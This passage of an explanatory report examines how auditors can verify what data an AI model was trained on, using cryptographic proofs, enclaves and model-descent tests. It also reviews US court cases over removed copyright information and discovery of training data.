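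Other systems save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an approved dataset through signed metadata without proving each training step. Liang and colleagues do not prove any of the training. In their system, the developer commits to the model's parameters, the auditor then picks some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, they estimate that proving the main operations would take 131 seconds.

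Our publisher could use such a system to verify the loss that a company reports for the publisher's article, even if the company keeps its model secret. But the loss would still be only a membership test, with an unknown false positive rate.

Each of these proofs applies to one exact set of parameters. The publisher must also know that the chatbot it uses runs on those parameters and that the developer did no further training after the proof. Liang and colleagues describe separate zero-knowledge systems that prove a committed model produced a given answer.

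### Relying on the hardware

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying the program's code. An auditor who trusts the chip can then trust that the developer ran the approved software.

Akgül and colleagues ran the program that selects training examples in an enclave, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. The calculations that updated the model ran outside the enclave, so its signed statement did not cover them. The researchers therefore combined the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof, and they point out that an enclave alone can't establish which data a developer used.

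| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking order and memory, repeating some steps (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus repeated steps | Full access to data and parameters, and tests that can miss small additions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | Cryptography |
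| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Cryptography, and separate evidence about the base model |
| Enclave for selecting data (Akgül and colleagues) | Not stated | 3% to 6% more time | The chip's maker, and whatever runs outside the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per test | Cryptography, but with no evidence about training data |

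No one has applied any of these methods to a full training run close to the size of Olmo 3's. For a model of that size, an auditor today would have to combine a commitment made before training with spot checks like those Choi and colleagues describe.

### Showing that one model derives from another

Sometimes the relevant training records belong to another company's model. For example, a start-up might fine-tune an open model and present the result as its own work. If an auditor could show that the start-up's model came from the open model, the open model's training records would also apply to the start-up's model.

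*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the order of the training data to test whether a start-up's model was built from an open model. A model tends to remember text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. The auditor takes a random sample of the open model's training documents, measures how well the start-up's model predicts each one, and tests whether it predicts those from later in the open model's training better.

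Because the open model's developer shuffled the documents at random, an unrelated model would favour the later ones only by chance. The false positive rate is therefore known, as it is with a publisher's random marks. The test can also distinguish descent from training on similar data. Two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on versions of the same corpus in different orders, and only the one whose order the researchers tested showed the pattern.

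The researchers tested more than 40 models that people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. They could also detect descent using only text that a model had written. This took several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if they first retrained copies of the open model on the last part of its data in new orders.

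If the open model's records include our article, that supports a claim that the start-up's model learned from it too, at least through the base model. The records can't support a claim that the start-up's model never learned from the article, because the start-up may have added its own data.

An auditor could try the same test on a developer's own log, since an invented order would normally show no pattern. But a dishonest developer could create the pattern by sorting documents according to how well the finished model predicts them. The test is convincing only if the developer fixed the order before training. Even then, a log with one article missing would pass easily, because the pattern appears only across many documents.

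### A valid proof of a wrong licence

Suppose a developer commits to its corpus before training, records the source and licence of every document, and proves every training step. If its deduplication program kept the blogger's copy of our article, the entry will have the wrong licence even though every hash matches and every proof is valid.

The proof ties the training run to a dataset containing that entry. It can't establish that the entry was correct when the developer made it, because who owns the article depends on facts outside the computer. The commitment would still help the publisher in a dispute, since the developer could not later deny having recorded the blog as the article's source.

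To estimate how many entries are wrong, an auditor has to investigate a sample of them, ideally chosen at random after the developer publishes the root. If the auditor checks 300 documents and every licence is correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the documents in the corpus have the wrong licence, which could still mean up to 10 million errors in a corpus of a billion documents.

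## What court cases have shown about missing records

If a developer's records are missing or wrong, a lawsuit may be the only way for a publisher to find out what happened. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. But the publisher may first have to survive a motion to dismiss. In ruling on the motion, the judge assumes the publisher's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim, so a publisher that wins at this stage has not yet proved anything about the developer.

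### The law on removing copyright information

Several publishers, authors and programmers have sued developers over the missing records themselves. They rely on section 1202(b) of the US copyright code, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section protects copyright management information, such as a work's title, author, copyright notice and terms of use, which is much the same as rights metadata. It forbids removing this information and, separately, distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed the information.

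In *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff lists what a publisher must show for a removal claim:

1. The work had copyright management information.
2. The defendant removed or altered it.
3. The defendant did so intentionally.
4. The defendant knew, or had good reason to know, that the removal would cause, enable or hide copyright infringement.

The fourth requirement excludes a lot of ordinary behaviour. Rakoff contrasts someone who strips the byline from a downloaded article to make it easier to read with a copywriting business that strips bylines and passes the articles off as its own. The third requirement also excludes a developer whose software drops authors' names by accident. Section 1202(b) therefore doesn't require developers to keep good records, and an empty author field is not in itself a violation.

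Section 1202(b) is useful to online publishers because courts have generally not required them to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing under it. The owner of an American work must register it before bringing an ordinary infringement suit, and many news sites don't register every article. Courts can also award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of section 1202(b).

### How The Intercept reconstructed the evidence

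The Intercept, an American news site, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2024. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data for GPT-4, so The Intercept's data scientist worked from what was public about earlier models. One of the datasets used to train those models, WebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well.

| Source searched | Who made it | Addresses from The Intercept's site |
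|---|---|---|
| List of the top 1,000 domains in WebText | OpenAI | 6,484 |
| OpenWebText, a recreation of WebText | Outsiders | 5,026 |
| Recreation of C4, a Google dataset made from Common Crawl | Outsiders | 2,753 |

The first figure is the best evidence of inclusion because it comes from OpenAI's own list. OpenWebText contained 22% fewer addresses from the site, so even a careful recreation can differ noticeably from the original. The C4 figure of 2,753 addresses is weaker still because it shows only what someone following Google's instructions would have collected, although The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had made a similar dataset from Common Crawl.

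The recreations were more useful for showing what happened to the rights metadata. None of the articles in the C4 recreation had a copyright notice or terms of use, and most lacked both the author and the title.

The Intercept blamed the text extraction tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, for the records missing from WebText. Dragnet keeps only the main text of an article, without the author, title or copyright notice. Newspaper can save the author and title, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose not to use that feature because it wanted the output to match Dragnet's. The Intercept attached examples of the two tools' output for three of its pages.

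An outsider can rerun a public tool to see what it drops, but it is much harder to reconstruct why OpenAI chose a setting. This matters because the claim depends on OpenAI having removed the information on purpose.

Judge Rakoff let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI proceed in November 2024 and explained his reasons in February 2025. He found it plausible that OpenAI knew ChatGPT might reproduce articles without their bylines, which users could then republish. The Intercept's data scientist had got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of three articles, though OpenAI said the prompts were contrived. Rakoff accepted that The Intercept was partly guessing, since OpenAI had kept its recent training data secret. He was not persuaded that removing bylines from a private dataset hides infringement.

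The judge in The Intercept's case dismissed the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had distributed the stripped articles to each other, because The Intercept had little evidence beyond the companies' partnership. He also dismissed the removal claim against Microsoft. The removal claim against OpenAI survived and later joined a group of copyright suits against the company that Judge Sidney Stein oversees in New York.

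### Raw Story and the question of injury

Raw Story and AlterNet, two other news sites, made a similar claim and at first lost. In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that they lacked standing, which in federal court requires a real injury. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* reports that she was not convinced that removing identifying information was a recognised kind of harm if nobody had distributed the resulting text. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), she also refused to let them rewrite their complaint.

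The appeal depended partly on how text extraction works. In March 2026, an OpenAI lawyer couldn't tell the appeals court whether the company's system had copied the articles while allegedly removing the information, as Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived the case by two votes to one (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the sites had standing because they had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorised copies of their articles while removing the information. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the sites would have suffered the same alleged harm if OpenAI had left the information in place.

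The court ordered the trial court to let the sites amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026), but did not decide whether removal is an injury on its own or whether OpenAI broke the law.

The majority's reasoning makes the pipeline's technical records more important. A typical extraction program reads the saved page and writes the main text to a new file, which creates another copy. If OpenAI still has its code and logs, they should show whether its program worked this way, and they might also help answer the question that its lawyer could not.

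### What OpenAI published about WebText

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and PCMag, had better evidence of distribution than The Intercept. Ziff Davis's removal and distribution claims both survived OpenAI's motion to dismiss in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), decided on December 15, 2025.

OpenAI published a sample of WebText on GitHub. Ziff Davis alleged that this sample contained the full text of hundreds of its articles, without copyright information. The accompanying licence, which used the same terms as the MIT licence, let anyone who downloaded the data change, share or sell it. If the allegation is true, anyone who downloaded the sample received Ziff Davis's articles under a licence that OpenAI had no authority to grant.

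OpenAI published the sample years before the lawsuit, so outsiders could search it. A developer that releases nothing is harder to sue for distributing training data. This gives companies a reason to keep their datasets private, even though openness would help auditors.

OpenAI argued that some of ChatGPT's answers included copyright information because they linked to the original articles, and the law's definition covers links to such information. Stein did not decide whether these links count, because the articles in the WebText sample had none. If courts accept the argument, the web address that FineWeb and similar corpora store with each document might have some legal value too.

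The ruling was less favourable to the signals publishers put on their websites. Ziff Davis had used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away, and it alleged that OpenAI ignored this. It brought a claim under a different section of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a work. Stein dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt, which does not block crawlers from reading a page, to a "keep off the grass" sign.

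### If the training was legal

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had violated section 1202(b) by stripping copyright notices from pirated e-books before training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim go ahead in March 2025. He thought it reasonable to infer that Meta had removed the notices to keep Llama from reproducing them, which would have revealed what was in its training data. A fair use ruling later decided the claim.

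That June, Chhabria ruled on the evidence before him that training on the authors' books was fair use. He then decided the section 1202(b) claim in Meta's favour, because removing a notice cannot conceal infringement if there was none. By this reasoning, the claim would have failed even if Meta had deliberately deleted every notice.

The authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If an appeals court reversed that decision, the basis for rejecting the other claim would also disappear.

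Stein may soon face the same issue. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in the news publishers' cases. Its motion repeatedly cites the 2015 ruling that Google's book search was fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) supports the fair use argument and adds that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. Missing records are part of that difficulty, since a developer can't ask permission from owners it can't identify. But that difficulty doesn't explain why a developer would discard an author's name that its software had already found.

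### New output and old notices

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, many of which require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and copyright notice. OpenAI and GitHub trained the programming assistants Codex and Copilot on this code. The programmers could allege more easily than the plaintiffs in the news cases that their work was in the training data, because the data reportedly covered all available public projects on the site.

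In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produced nearly identical code without the notices. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepted that they had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it ruled against them on their section 1202(b) claim, finding that Copilot creates new works and that a notice cannot be removed from a work that never had one.

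The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed the notices from the training data. The court treated this argument as forfeited and didn't consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not sufficiently indicated that they wanted to pursue it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a developer breaks the law by stripping notices from its training copies, which is what The Intercept and Raw Story allege.

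*Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), acknowledges that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. A publisher would also need other facts, such as the settings of an extraction program. The article's subtitle, "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case", overstates the result. CCIA is a trade group that filed a brief supporting the companies.

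A day after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Doe v. GitHub, Anthropic cited it against a section 1202(b) claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling should help Anthropic against a claim about new output, but much less against one about notices removed from copies of the original lyrics.

### Matching pirated books to a catalogue

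In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, good catalogue records made it possible to identify hundreds of thousands of works. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books.

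The lawyers then needed a list of the works. The pirate libraries had catalogue data with titles, authors and ISBNs or ASINs (Amazon's equivalent), so the lawyers could remove duplicates and match the rest to the Copyright Office's registration records. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or ASIN and a registration that met certain deadlines. The final list had about 482,460 works, or roughly one for every 15 copies. The settlement is therefore worth about $3,100 per work before legal fees.

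Each identifier linked a file to a public register of rights, so nobody had to work out where the files came from by reading their text. Judge Alsup refused to certify a similar class for Books3, partly because its files were harder to match to particular works.

A book on the list was in the libraries Anthropic downloaded, but that does not prove that any model was trained on it. The list leaves out books without a qualifying registration, so a book that isn't on it could still have been in the files. Our publisher couldn't use the same method because a web article has no ISBN. The closest equivalent is its web address, but no public register links addresses to copyright owners.

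### The book datasets OpenAI deleted

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists two book datasets, Books1 and Books2, with about 67 billion tokens between them. Authors who sued the company wanted to search both. In court papers that became public in May 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had stopped using the datasets for training in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because nobody was using them. The two employees who created the datasets had since left the company. The lawyers said OpenAI had kept the rest of GPT-3's training data, and they offered to let the authors' lawyers inspect it.

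The authors' lawyers then asked why OpenAI had deleted them. The company later argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in these cases, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She noted that OpenAI had said lack of use was a reason, then tried to withdraw that explanation. OpenAI said it would appeal.

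OpenAI admits the deletion, but the authors' suspicion that it wanted to destroy evidence is still an allegation. A company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys electronic evidence after that point, a court can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. The authors filed their suits in 2023, a year after the deletion, so they would have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have expected a lawsuit at the time of the deletion.

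Without the files, the authors can try to reconstruct the datasets' contents from old code, messages and former employees' testimony. They could also examine the pirate library that they believe supplied the books, but its contents change over time. If a copy of the datasets turned up, they would have no published hash to check it against.

### Searching the data under supervision

In September 2024, OpenAI and the authors suing it agreed on a procedure for inspecting the data that OpenAI still had. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secure computer with no internet connection. They had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside.

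The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines. In a November 2024 letter to the court, their lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure or the original file names. The lawyers said they could not use the recovered data to determine where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles to build its models.

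They added that they had no reason to think OpenAI had done this on purpose. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. On either account, the searchers had lost some of the information that linked a match to its dataset. They had to repeat work that a saved index of document identifiers and positions would have made much easier.

### What discovery can establish, and at what price

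Unlike a membership test, a search of the training files can directly settle a claim that a work was included and, if the files are complete, support a claim that it was left out. The publisher needs internal messages and testimony to show why a developer removed the bylines, because no outside test can show that.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of its models' outputs. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. An outsider who tests ChatGPT today sees only filtered answers, so the logs could reveal copying that nobody can now reproduce. But they show only what the models produced, so they don't replace a search of the training data.

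The process is slow and expensive. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. Discovery can also affect people outside the dispute. The court had earlier ordered OpenAI to turn over about 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, after finding that this would not compromise users' privacy (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Ordered to Turn Over Millions of ChatGPT Records*, 2025).

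Courts limit discovery to keep these costs down. Ziff Davis wanted its case to cover nine newer models, including GPT-5, but Stein put that part on hold because it would have required many more witnesses and documents. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the evidence in these cases mostly concerns models the company has replaced.

Confidentiality rules also keep much of the evidence from the public. If the Times's experts find our publisher's article while searching OpenAI's files, they probably can't tell the publisher. To find out, the publisher would need its own lawsuit or a disclosure law much more detailed than the one xAI is challenging in California.
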